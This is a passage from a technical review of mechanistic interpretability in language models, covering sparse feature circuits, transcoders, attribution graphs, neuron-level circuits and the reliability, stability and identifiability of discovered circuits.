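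These sizes are also approximate, because the sweep tested only certain values. When Punzo and colleagues repeated the search on pairs that all four models got right, Qwen's circuit was one step smaller, with 8,836 edges and a faithfulness of 0.89.

Restoring the behaviour takes thousands of edges in three of the four models, but ablating just the 20 highest-ranked edges destroyed it in every model, as the last column of the table shows. Ablating any of the other 20-edge sets tested left a faithfulness of at least 0.58. The top 20 edges may not be specific to animacy, however. The edge from the token embeddings to the first MLP ranked near the top, and the same edge was essential for subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small.

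The required circuit size also depends on the answers. When the targets were names of people and of things such as places and products, only 1,358 edges were needed to pass 85% in Llama, and 1,272 of them were in its original circuit. The smaller circuit had a faithfulness of 0.97 and favored the right kind of name on both prompts in 81% of pairs. The original circuit of 16,806 edges had a lower faithfulness, 0.91, but favored the right kind on both prompts in 89% of pairs.

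Even the large circuits did not reproduce all of the models' behavior. On sentences from another dataset, with names as targets, the full models correctly preferred a person 84% to 94% of the time, while the original circuits did so only 5% to 52% of the time.

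## Circuits built from features and neurons

Most of the circuits so far connect whole attention heads and MLP layers. These units are coarse because a single head or layer can do several jobs. The S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small pass on both the repeated name's identity and its position, so an edge from one of them doesn't show which of the two a later head uses. A circuit that contains a whole MLP layer doesn't show which of the layer's thousands of hidden neurons matter.

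If the nodes are features instead, each one may be narrow enough to label, and an edge shows that one property affects another. But the graph becomes far larger, and it depends on a dictionary that reconstructs the model's activations imperfectly.

### Sparse feature circuits

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used SAE latents as nodes in Pythia-70M, a model with 70 million parameters. They trained SAEs on the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of every layer, and wrote each activation as

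x = c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + … + b + ε

where the c's are the latents' coefficients, the f's are their directions, b is a constant and ε is the reconstruction error. Because the error is included, the sum equals the activation exactly, and rewriting the model this way doesn't change its output. Each latent is a node, and so is each error term. The errors accounted for 1% to 15% of the variance.

Marks and colleagues scored each node by attribution patching, averaging the gradient over ten blends of the node's two values. They kept the nodes whose average effect exceeded a threshold in absolute value. They then scored the edges between these nodes in a similar way and applied a second threshold.

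Marks and colleagues tested their circuits on subject–verb agreement. "The athlete that the managers like" should continue with "does", and "The athletes that the managers like" with "do". Across four sentence types, feature circuits of fewer than 100 nodes recovered most of the model's preference for the right verb. Their neurons were the plain coordinates of the same activations, and circuits of these needed about 1,500 nodes to recover half of the preference.

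This comparison favours the SAEs, because an error node is a whole vector while a neuron is a single number. When Marks and colleagues removed the error nodes from the residual stream, performance dropped severely. Removing only the error nodes of the attention and MLP outputs did less damage. Marks and colleagues measured faithfulness only from layer 2 onwards, since earlier nodes mostly respond to particular words that may not occur in the test sentences.

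Raising the threshold until 86 nodes remained produced a circuit small enough to label by hand. Some latents detect whether the subject is singular or plural and directly promote matching verbs. In a second route, latents that detect the boundaries of relative clauses and prepositional phrases help move information about the subject's number to the end of the clause. Much of the same circuit handles sentences with openings such as "The secretaries near the cars". However, the 86-node circuit's faithfulness was only 0.21, meaning that it accounts for about a fifth of the behaviour.

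A partial circuit can still be useful. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier on biographies of male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted profession perfectly. On a balanced set, its answers matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time and their profession only 61.9%. Marks and colleagues read the texts that activated the 67 latents in the classifier's circuit, judged 55 of the latents irrelevant to profession, and ablated those. The answers then matched gender 54.0% of the time and profession 88.5%. Retraining on the same biased data raised the match with profession to 93.1%, about as good as training on balanced data. They couldn't try this with neurons because hardly any were interpretable.

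### Why transcoders help

SAE latents are awkward nodes when an MLP lies between them. The MLP is nonlinear, so one latent's effect on another depends on whatever else is active at that token. A transcoder avoids this by imitating the MLP's computation. Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, give the basic form:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

output ≈ W_dec z + b_dec

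Here x is the MLP's input, and training brings the result close to the MLP's output while keeping only a few entries of z active. An SAE has the same structure, but it reconstructs the activation it takes as input.

Each entry of z is a feature with an encoder vector that reads from the residual stream and a decoder vector that writes to it. Suppose a feature in layer 3 has an activation of 3, and the dot product of its decoder vector with the encoder vector of a feature in layer 8 is 0.4. Ignoring normalisation, the first feature adds 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 to the second feature's input through the residual stream. This dot product is the same for every prompt.

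These fixed weights aren't a circuit by themselves. If two features are never active together, the connection between them has no effect on the model, even if its weight is large. Researchers therefore usually study the connections on one prompt at a time.

### An attribution graph, step by step

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic developed such a method using an 18-layer model and the larger Claude 3.5 Haiku. The method produces an attribution graph, which shows how the features active on one prompt contribute to later features and to the output. A standard example is the prompt "The state containing Dallas has its capital in", which should continue with "Austin". The prompt never mentions Texas, so the question is whether the model computes "Texas" as an intermediate step.

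The first step is to train a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads from one layer but can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. This shortens the graph when a model strengthens the same information repeatedly. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders gave a chain of seven Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version reduced to features in layer 1. But the shorter graph did not show the Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other from layer to layer, as the longer one did.

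Replacing every MLP with the transcoder is too inaccurate for explaining a particular answer. In the 18-layer model, the replacement preserved the most likely next token on only about half of the test prompts. The second step therefore adds the transcoder's error back at every layer and token, and freezes the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their original values for the prompt being studied. The resulting "local replacement model" gives exactly the original output for that prompt, but it may respond differently from the original model once an experimenter changes something.

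Freezing makes the third step simple. The only nonlinearity left is each feature's own activation threshold, so the edge from feature s to feature t is

A = (activation of s) × (weight from s to t)

and the edges into t sum to its input. The weight covers all routes through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. No source input is involved, so an edge measures a feature's contribution relative to its being inactive. With invented numbers, part of the Dallas graph might look like this:

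| Edge from | Edge to | Activation × weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | Texas | 3 × 0.8 | 2.4 |
| State | Texas | 3 × 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Error | Texas | – | 0.3 |
| Texas | Say Austin | 3 × 0.6 | 1.8 |
| Capital | Say Austin | 3 × 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Dallas | Say Austin | 3 × 0.1 | 0.3 |

Both targets receive a total of 3, which is also their activation if it exceeds the threshold.

A real graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt, so the fourth step is pruning. The method takes the absolute value of each edge and divides it by the total of all edges into the same node. If A is the matrix of these shares, then

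B = A + A² + A³ + …

adds up the influence along paths of every length. In the example, Dallas supplies 10% of the input to "say Austin" directly, and 80% of the 60% that comes through Texas. Its total influence is 0.10 + 0.48 = 0.58. The state feature and the error node have an influence of 0.06 each, so pruning would remove them first. Ameisen and colleagues could typically remove nine tenths of the nodes while losing a fifth of the explained behaviour.

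Even then, hundreds of nodes may remain, so the fifth step is to group similar ones by hand into "supernodes". On a prompt about the acronym of the "National Digital Analytics Group", three features responded to the word "digital" in different contexts, but only its first letter mattered for the acronym. For the capitals question in Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's researchers used groups for Dallas, Texas, state, capital, "say a capital" and "say Austin". Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping, but no method covered all the groupings they needed.

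In a joint report from five organisations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe the graph for Gemma 2 2B, in which Texas features become active before "say Austin" features. The graph also contains shortcuts directly from Dallas to Austin, as in the last row of the table. So this small model seems to combine two-step reasoning with a direct association.

### Checking the graph in the original model

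The graph describes the replacement model, so the last step is to intervene in the original model. Ameisen and colleagues usually set all the features in a group to the negative of their normal values and measured how other groups and the output changed. They kept the attention patterns fixed here too.

The graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku computing 36 + 59 had separate routes for the last digit and the approximate size of the answer. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the last-digit route weakened, the size route stayed mostly intact, and the model answered 98 instead of 95. This is good evidence for two routes. However, they typically tried several ranges of layers and reported the one with the largest effect, so the test confirms the direction of an effect better than its size.

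In a broader comparison, one feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablating the first. Changes to the original model and the replacement model also had similar effects one layer later (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the effects differed considerably more over further layers. Short paths in a graph are therefore more reliable than long ones.

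Yang and colleagues extended the method to images in Gemma 3 4B, but they ran all their interventions in a replacement model, which had transcoders in place of the original MLPs. These interventions can show that the graph describes the replacement model correctly, but not that the original model works the same way.

### What the graph omits

Because attention is frozen, the graph can show what information a head moved but not why the head attended where it did. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku continues "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph shows a direct contribution from the first "Sally" to the answer, but it omits the interesting part, which is how the model used the repeated "Aunt" to find that name. Earlier work on induction heads had already explained this, so Ameisen and colleagues concede that the new method is a step backwards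 here.

Error nodes are a second gap, because they have no incoming edges and any path traced back to one ends there. When Ameisen and colleagues analyzed one sample prompt, 61% of the influence on the output came from the prompt's tokens with a cross-layer transcoder, and 37% with ordinary transcoders. The rest came from error nodes. For a request for malware written with scrambled spelling and capitals, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were errors, so the graph couldn't show what had triggered the model's refusal.

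The graph also omits inactive features, although a feature's inactivity can explain an answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features, which other features suppress when the model recognises a name. A graph for a question about Michael Jordan doesn't show the suppressed features. To find them, Ameisen and colleagues needed a matched second prompt, which attribution graphs don't otherwise require. They compared the question with one about "Michael Batkin", an unknown name, on which the features were active.

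Attribution graphs have two further limits. Each graph covers a single prompt, so it may show how a model adds 57 and 39 without showing how it adds numbers in general. Lindsey and colleagues also point out that transcoders, like SAEs, can break geometric structures into separate features. Other researchers have found evidence that language models represent numbers on a helix and add them by trigonometric operations, whereas attribution graphs of addition contain "lookup table" features, each for certain combinations of digits.

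### Tracing why a head attends

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, fill part of the gap left by frozen attention. Before the softmax, a head's score for a pair of tokens is

score = x_qᵀ W x_k

where x_q is the activation at the token that receives information, x_k is the activation at the token that could supply it, and W combines the head's query and key matrices. If SAEs rewrite both activations as sums of features, the score becomes a sum over pairs of features, one from each token, plus terms for the constants and errors.

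Suppose a query feature at the second "Aunt" has a strength of 2. At "Sally", a "name of an aunt or uncle" feature has a strength of 3 and a general "first name" feature has a strength of 2. If W gives the query feature's pairings with these two features weights of 0.5 and 0.25, they contribute 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 and 2 × 2 × 0.25 = 1, and the score is 4. A name such as "Peter" with only the "first name" feature, also at a strength of 2, would score 1. After the softmax, "Sally" would get about 20 times (e³) as much attention as "Peter". These numbers are invented, but Kamath and colleagues found both kinds of interaction in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

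They also had to work out which heads carry each edge of the graph. With transcoders, information can pass through chains of heads in different layers, and the number of possible chains grows exponentially with the number of layers crossed. Kamath and colleagues instead trained an SAE on the residual stream at every layer and drew edges only between adjacent layers, so an edge can pass through several heads in one layer but never through a chain. The disadvantage is that links through MLPs are no longer linear.

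On the "Aunt Sally" text, one set of heads copies "Aunt" to the first "Sally", which activates the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature there. At the second "Aunt", other heads respond to this feature and retrieve the name. When Kamath and colleagues removed the feature from the key side of roughly 3% to 10% of the model's heads and left it in place everywhere else, the model predicted generic aunt names instead. If they also froze the attention of the other heads, they had to remove the feature from fewer than half as many. This suggests that other heads otherwise compensate, as the backup heads do in GPT-2 small.

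Multiple-choice questions had posed the same problem. When Claude 3.5 Haiku chose option B after being asked what year the Second World War ended, the original graph showed only that "B" came from the letter B in the question. The new method showed that certain heads tend to attend to "correct answer" features on the correct option, especially when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer.

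The method explains a head's score for each token, but the attention weight on that token also depends on the scores of all the other tokens. A head may attend to one token mainly because something lowers another token's score. Kamath and colleagues can find such cases by inspection but not automatically.

### Greater-Than through a transcoder

Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* tests attribution graphs on the Greater-Than task, which Hanna and colleagues had already analysed by hand in GPT-2 small. They found that attention heads retrieve the starting year and late MLPs favour the years above it. Since MLPs do the comparison, freezing attention should matter less here than on the "Aunt Sally" text.

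The interpretability company Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 features and built a graph for "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". The researchers then took the features with the strongest edges to the ten most likely outputs and measured which endings each feature promoted as the starting year varied.

The graph led from the starting year to the final token, as expected, and it contained features that promote larger numbers. But these features worked differently from the neurons in the manual account, which promoted higher endings for later starting years. The feature that contributed most to the answer "18" promoted endings above 60 regardless of the starting year, so it would promote 62 even after 1790. Another was active only for starting years from 6 to 14 and promoted endings between about 10 and 30. Another promoted even endings after odd starting years,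 which does not help with this task.

Part of the difference may arise because Hanna and colleagues combined many prompts, while Goodfire chose features on a single prompt with the year 1711, which favours features specialised for years near 11. Lindsey and colleagues also attribute the narrowness to sparse training, which rewards specialised features, and suggest combining graphs from many starting years. The replication therefore supports using attribution graphs to find relevant parts, but someone who saw only this graph might conclude that GPT-2 small uses a collection of special cases.

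### Circuits of plain neurons

All these methods require a trained dictionary, which takes considerable computation to produce. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (ICML 2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues question whether the dictionary is necessary. They repeated the agreement test in Llama 3.1 8B with two changes.

The first change Arora and colleagues made was to use the MLP's hidden neurons. Earlier comparisons had used the coordinates of the MLP's output, which its final matrix produces by mixing the hidden neurons together. The MLP applies its nonlinear function to each hidden neuron separately, which encourages features to align with individual hidden neurons. The output coordinates have no similar property. This change alone made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

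The second was a better attribution score, RelP. It needs one backward pass, with the attention patterns, the normalisation factors and part of the MLP's nonlinear function held constant. This is close to what an attribution graph does, but without a transcoder. Arora and colleagues tested the resulting circuits in the original model.

With both changes, about 200 neurons accounted almost entirely for the model's preference for the right verb. Setting all other hidden neurons to their averages preserved the preference, while setting these 200 to their averages removed it. SAE circuits were no sparser, which undermines the earlier claim that neuron circuits must be far larger, at least for this task.

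The 200 neurons explain only part of subject-verb agreement. The ablations left the attention layers intact, so the count omits the heads that bring the subject's number to the verb. The edges are also much less sparse than the nodes. Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 edges to exceed 80% faithfulness.

Arora and colleagues also traced the capitals question in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. On the Dallas prompt, 257 neurons had high scores, and the researchers picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions, which fell into the same six groups as in Anthropic's study. Changing a group's strength altered the model's top prediction for every group except "state", and the changes matched the groups' labels. With the Texas group suppressed, for instance, the model still named a state capital, but not Austin. In most of 50 such questions, changing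 a single "say a capital" neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital.

The agreement between two models and two kinds of unit is encouraging, but the groups aren't independent evidence because Arora and colleagues selected the neurons by hand and already knew which groups to expect.

Whether dictionaries are still worth training depends on interpretability as well as circuit size. Marks and colleagues' human raters found SAE latents easier to interpret than neurons, but those neurons were output coordinates. Ameisen and colleagues found transcoder features clearly better than hidden neurons on several measures, including interpretability, but they selected the neurons only by how active they were, without tracing their effects. A fair test would apply the same tracing method to features and neurons and ask people to explain the results.

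### Combining subspaces and circuits

Grouping features turns a circuit's node back into a subspace. If the "Texas" group contains features with decoder vectors d₁, d₂ and so on, patching the group means

h′ = h_b + Σ (zᵢ,source − zᵢ,base) dᵢ

which moves the state within the space that these vectors span. Patching that whole span with P Pᵀ isn't the same operation. Suppose d₁ is (1, 0, 0) and d₂ is (0.6, 0.8, 0). The first feature's activation falls from 2 on the base input to 0 on the source input, and the second's rises from 0 to 5. Patching the group adds −2d₁ + 5d₂ = (1, 4, 0). If the reconstruction error also differs by (0.5, −0.5, 0) between the two runs, patching the plane adds (1.5, 3.5, 0), because it copies everything that lies there.

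Patching the group of features is more selective than patching the plane, but it misses whatever the dictionary failed to capture. Patching the plane includes the missing part, along with any unrelated information in the same directions. If both patches have the same effect, the choice of features probably isn't responsible for the result.

A group of features can also be a better node than any single feature in it. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and no single feature was active on all of them. A circuit built from individual features would therefore contain different nodes on different prompts, even if "say during" is a single concept in the model.

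Experimenters can also use a circuit to choose where to test a subspace. The IOI task in Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, for example, limits the search for subspaces to the outputs of four chosen heads. Makelov and colleagues instead trained a direction first, then used the known circuit to confirm that the right heads write to it.

An experimenter could test the Dallas graph in a similar way, by training a subspace at the layer and token where the Texas features are active, with a prompt about Oakland as the source. Patching the subspace should change the answer from Austin to Sacramento. A subspace that only held the upcoming answer would also pass this test, so a second base prompt could ask which state Dallas is in, and the patch should change "Texas" to "California". A third could ask about Dallas's football team, and the patch should not change that answer.

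The graph would also help explain why a patch failed. In Gemma 2 2B, part of the support for "Austin" comes directly from Dallas, so even a perfect patch of the state might not always change the answer. The subspace would then seem not to hold the state if we looked only at its accuracy.

Subspaces can describe edges as well as nodes. Claude 3.5 Haiku continues "I always loved visiting Aunt Mary Sue. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt Mary" with "Sue". Kamath and colleagues found that the heads responsible match "Mary" with "token after Mary" and, separately, match the two tokens' "name of an aunt or uncle" features. The two pairs interacted little, so explaining these heads' attention takes at least two dimensions. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* searches for such subspaces directly. It splits the space where a head compares queries with keys into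 a few interpretable, low-dimensional parts, and the head's attention score is high when a query and a key align within them.

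## Whether a discovered circuit is the one responsible

Using a circuit to decide where to train a subspace makes sense only if the model uses that circuit. The main evidence is usually a faithfulness score, but a high score is not conclusive. The score may be higher for a worse circuit than for a better one, or other prompts might have produced a different circuit. The model might also use the same components for every task, or a very different circuit might fit equally well.

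### When the score prefers the worse circuit

A faithfulness test replaces the signals from everything outside the circuit, so the circuit's components compute on inputs they may never get in the intact model. Geng and colleagues call this context distortion. They asked whether it can make a worse circuit score higher than a better one of the same size.

Four of the tasks had circuits from earlier research: IOI, Greater-Than, completing Python documentation and forming acronyms. Ten more tasks came from InterpBench, a 2024 collection of small transformers built to carry out specified computations, so we know the correct circuit for each.

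Each circuit received two scores. Faithfulness was the circuit's negative KL divergence from the full model on 100 prompts, so higher is better. The held-out score was how often, on 100 other prompts, the circuit gave the full model's answer or, for Greater-Than, any valid year. A pair of circuits is misranked if the one with the higher faithfulness has the lower held-out score.

They first generated circuits by swapping randomly chosen parts of each known circuit for parts outside it, so that they could test evaluation separately from discovery. The table gives the share of misranked pairs for each kind of replacement signal. The number in brackets is the average held-out loss, in percentage points, from choosing the wrong circuit of a misranked pair.

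| Task | Resampling | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 6.1% (2.8) | 24.7% (6.3) | 19.5% (15.0) |
| Greater-Than | 4.4% (1.2) | 6.2% (1.1) | 53.4% (25.5) |
| Python documentation | 5.6% (1.5) | 12.7% (3.6) | 18.6% (5.5) |
| Acronyms | 7.8% (4.0) | 20.2% (15.7) | 33.8% (25.5) |

On Greater-Than, faithfulness ranked the worse circuit higher 53.4% of the time with zeros, compared with 4.4% with resampling. The comparison favors resampling, because the held-out score also comes from resampled runs. A held-out score based on zeros might make resampling look bad. The two replacements rank circuits very differently, but we can't tell from these rates alone which ranking is closer to the truth.

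Some misranking would occur even without context distortion, because KL divergence and agreement on answers measure different things. Suppose the full model gives two answers probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45. A circuit that gives them 0.49 and 0.51 has a divergence of 0.007 but a different top answer, while a circuit that gives them 0.95 and 0.05 has the same top answer but a divergence of 0.69.

Geng and colleagues then compared circuits that discovery methods had produced, pairing only circuits of the same size from the same method. On the four tasks from earlier research, resampling misranked 13.2% of pairs from Edge-SP (a method that trains a mask over the edges), 15.9% from EAP, 20.6% from ACDC and 24.4% from EAP-IG. Using the logit difference or the probability difference instead of KL divergence hardly changed the overall misranking rate.

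The misrankings are less serious than these rates suggest, because the average loss in a misranked pair was only 0.9 to 2.0 points, depending on the method. Each held-out prompt was run with three different source prompts, so a single changed answer changes the score by a third of a point. Many of the pairs must have been close to ties.

The best evidence for context distortion is a repair experiment. Geng and colleagues took 100 misranked pairs with held-out gaps of at least half a point and restored some of the signals the circuits would have received in the intact model. For each pair, they tried up to 50 random sets of connections to find one that made the better circuit rank higher on faithfulness, then checked it on new prompts. This succeeded for 96 of the 100 pairs. In 60 of them, restoring about 5% of the candidate groups of connections was enough, typically those leading into a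 single component.

So the replacement signals clearly affect the ranking, but they may not explain most misrankings. The gaps averaged 3.4 points, and with 50 attempts, almost any disturbance might reverse some close pairs. It would help to know how often the same search turns a correct ranking into a wrong one. Geng and colleagues warn against using restoration as a new score, since the restored signals may contain information that the circuit can't compute.

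InterpBench also shows a limit of the held-out score. EAP-IG's circuits matched or beat the known circuit's average on all ten tasks. On one task, they agreed with the full model 100% of the time, compared with 97.8% for the circuit the model was built to use. As Geng and colleagues acknowledge, a circuit that reproduces the model's answers better isn't necessarily closer to its mechanism.

### Circuits that change with the prompts

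The circuit an experimenter finds also depends on which prompts they collected. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a discovered circuit as an estimate that should come with a margin of error, like a survey average.

The exact effect of patching an edge in GPT-2 small varied across prompts, with a standard deviation of roughly half the mean. For EAP's estimates of these effects, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. A discovery method averages such scores across prompts and then applies a cutoff, so a small change in the average can add an edge to the circuit or remove one.

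To see how much this matters, they ran EAP-IG repeatedly on IOI, Greater-Than and subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B. They used bootstrap samples, which are datasets of the same size drawn from the original prompts with replacement. They compared the resulting circuits by the Jaccard index, the number of shared edges divided by the number of edges in at least one of the two circuits. The average index across bootstrap samples was 0.56, the same as for two circuits of 100 edges that share 72 (72 / 128).

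Fresh prompts from the same source gave a higher average of 0.79, and paraphrased prompts gave 0.80. Oddly, resampling the same prompts changed the circuits more than using new ones did, possibly because a bootstrap sample contains only about 63% of the distinct prompts and so has less variety. The paraphrasing average leaves out subject–verb agreement, so the averages aren't fully comparable.

The discovery method's settings affected the result even more. In the instruction-tuned Llama, two versions of EAP-IG found Greater-Than circuits with 10 and 28 edges that shared three edges, a Jaccard index of 0.086. One version took the median of the scores across prompts and used source activations as replacements, while the other took the sum and used average activations. Both circuits disagreed with the full model on about a fifth of the prompts.

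The equivalent result for IOI is weaker evidence. The overlap was as low as 0.07, but those circuits had at most 12 edges and gave a different answer from the model on at least 69% of prompts. They don't explain the behaviour, so there is little reason to expect them to resemble each other.

One reply is that circuits can look different and still do the same thing. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, using a copying task in which a model given "A B C D … A B C" has to predict D. They kept the task fixed but varied the tokens, drawing them from four frequency bands, from rare to common, or from a mixture. They ran ACDC three times per condition in each of five Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, producing 75 circuits.

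Bayat Makou and colleagues tested the circuit for each token-frequency band on every band, and found that edges unique to one band's circuit helped on all of them. The circuits were therefore less specialised than they looked, although those for rare tokens were larger. The edges shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model above 70 million parameters. Swapping internal states between bands also suggested that the model represents rare and common tokens interchangeably here.

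Finding no differences is convincing only if the tests could have detected them. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on a cue in the prompt: copy a token from the prompt, or ignore the prompt and answer from memory. In six of these models, direct ablation confirmed that the rules used different components, and the same tests detected the difference. Their conclusion still covers only connections between whole components. The model could treat rare tokens differently inside a head or MLP layer without changing these circuits.

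### When the differences are real

Testing a circuit on other prompts can also give the opposite result. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) wrote 32 variants of four tasks. Some variants changed the grammar, some the difficulty (such as three people in an IOI sentence instead of two), and some the subject matter (such as letters instead of names). For each pair of related variants, they tested whether the circuit found on one was about as faithful on the other as that variant's own circuit, allowing for random variation in the test prompts.

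Out of 136 pairs of circuits across three models, both circuits transferred in 43, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7. When only one transfers, it may contain the other's mechanism plus something more, or the two may partially overlap. The seven pairs in which neither transferred are the clearest evidence for different mechanisms within one task.

Of the 136 pairs, 101 came from a single task, entity binding. A prompt might place a key in box D and a rose in box C, and the model has to name what box D contains. In Qwen 2.5 7B, the circuit for questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on its own prompts but only 0.27 when the question was about the eighth. All nine pairs from a task about repeating sequences transferred both ways. How often prompts for the same task rely on different mechanisms therefore depends heavily on the task.

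Edge overlap predicted transfer poorly. The median Jaccard index was 0.54 for pairs that transferred in both directions, 0.55 for pairs that transferred in only one, and 0.45 for pairs that transferred in neither. This agrees with Bayat Makou and colleagues' main point that comparing circuits' structure can't replace testing what they do.

A faithfulness score can also fail to show that a circuit is two circuits merged. Rai and colleagues ran EAP-IG in Llama 3.1 8B on an equal mix of addition and entity binding, and the resulting circuit had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding. Circuits found on a single task failed on the other, scoring −0.17 and 0.12. Of the mixed circuit's edges, 28% belonged to both single-task circuits, 15% only to the addition circuit and 55% only to the entity-binding circuit, so the method had merged two circuits.

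Their remedy is to sort the prompts before looking for a circuit:

1. Score every edge separately on each prompt.
2. For each prompt, mark the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total score.
3. Reduce these patterns to 20 numbers per prompt with principal components, and group similar prompts by a standard clustering method.
4. Run an ordinary discovery method on each group.

The clustering separated prompts from different tasks perfectly. It also mostly put the two variants in different groups in all seven pairs where neither circuit transferred. In four of those seven, the groups' circuits clearly specialised in different variants, compared with two when Rai and colleagues split the prompts at random. For the other 129 pairs, clustering wasn't consistently better than a random split. Within a task, they also had to specify the number of groups. They present the groups as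 hypotheses to test, which seems right, particularly since the clustering relies on the same noisy edge scores as ordinary discovery.

### Circuits that serve every task

A circuit might be stable because it contains parts the model needs for everything. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani test this in five models on six tasks, including addition, IOI, Boolean logic and school science questions.

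For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they took the highest-scoring 10% of units as that prompt's circuit. A task's circuit consists of the units that appear in at least half of its prompts' circuits. They measured consistency as the share of a typical prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit.

The specificity test compares the damage from ablating different circuits. Suppose a model's accuracy on addition falls by 70 points when the addition circuit is ablated, and by an average of 65 points when another task's circuit is ablated. The specificity gap is then 5 points. A gap near zero means that ablating a task's own circuit hurts accuracy on that task about as much, on average, as ablating another task's circuit.

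| Units and scoring method | Median consistency | Average specificity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP layers, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP layers, RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Circuits of whole components are consistent but barely specific, while neuron circuits are the reverse. Li and Subramani repeated the experiment with SAE latents in Gemma 2 2B, hoping the latents would be both consistent and specific. The latents were only slightly more consistent than neurons and about equally specific. The average gap was 28.3% of the model's original accuracy for latents and 29.7% for neurons. Li and Subramani call this evidence preliminary because it comes from one model.

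Scoring method affected the component circuits more than task did. EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had an average Jaccard index of 0.56, whereas EAP-IG's and RelP's circuits for the same task had an index of only 0.23. Someone who used a different method for each task could easily mistake the effect of the method for a difference between the tasks.

In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 components belonged to the EAP-IG circuits of all six tasks. Fourteen were MLP layers and three were attention heads. One head mostly attended to the start of the prompt, whatever the task, and the other two attended to whichever tokens mattered for each task.

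There are two good objections to this finding. First, setting a whole MLP layer to zero is a blunt test, because later layers may depend on its output for almost any text. Mean ablation led to the same conclusions, but it is blunt too. Second, the test only compares lists of components. Two tasks might use the same MLP layer through different connections, or through different directions in its output, and a subspace patch could separate them where an ablation can't. Li and Subramani say their results apply less directly to interventions on directions.

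They also suggest that reuse may be something to study rather than a defect. A model that applies one retrieval operation to many problems might generalise better than one with a separate mechanism for each. In that case the shared part is a real circuit, but calling it "the addition circuit" would be misleading. Addition was the only task for which the unshared components were strongly task-specific. When they ablated only the components that the addition circuit didn't share with another task's circuit, the model lost 95% of its accuracy on addition and an average of 25% on the other tasks.

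The specificity of neurons may be weaker evidence than it looks. All the addition prompts contain numbers and a request for a sum, so a neuron that only responds to this format could appear in the circuit and be specific to the task without doing any arithmetic. In IOI, ablating the neuron circuit also left accuracy unchanged.

### Several explanations that fit equally well

Even if a circuit is faithful, stable and specific, a different circuit may meet the same criteria. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the available data could in principle determine it uniquely. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, by Méloux and three colleagues, tests whether explanations of networks are identifiable.

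The networks tested were small enough to check every possibility. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. One algorithm for XOR finds "A or B" and "A and B", then requires the former without the latter. Another finds "A without B" and "B without A", then accepts either. Their outputs are identical but their intermediate steps differ, so one would hope that at most one of them describes what a particular set of neurons does.

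The results did not identify a unique algorithm or a unique location for it in the network. Many different circuits computed XOR perfectly on their own, and a single circuit had several valid interpretations as logic gates. Both candidate algorithms tested for causal alignment reached perfect interchange intervention accuracy, each in several places in the network. The measurements were error-free and every input was available, so more data of the same kind wouldn't help.

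This problem is different from the instability of EAP-IG. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard point out that noisy estimates can make circuits vary even if there is one right answer. In that case, better estimates would reduce the variation.

A tiny XOR network may also be unrepresentative of language models, but researchers have found similar results at larger scales. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) defines strong non-uniqueness as the existence of two circuits that are both faithful on the same task but share few edges, and Rai and colleagues cite it for showing that such circuits exist in language models. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tests every subset of selected groups of neurons in pretrained models from three families. Alternative circuits were common when a model had low confidence in its answer and rarer when its confidence was high. In one of the paper's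 experiments, zero ablation and resampling disagreed completely about the same neurons.

How much this matters depends on the alternatives. If a model has two routes that are each enough to produce an answer, two different circuits can both be correct, and the mistake is to call either one the only circuit. In the copying task, the alternatives seemed to be different samples of one mechanism. The XOR case is more troubling because the explanations contradict each other about the network's intermediate computations. Méloux and colleagues discuss the pragmatic reply that an explanation only has to predict the network's behaviour and let us change it. That may be enough for some purposes, but rival explanations that have given the same predictions on every test so far can still differ on the next one.

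### Dead salmon and random networks

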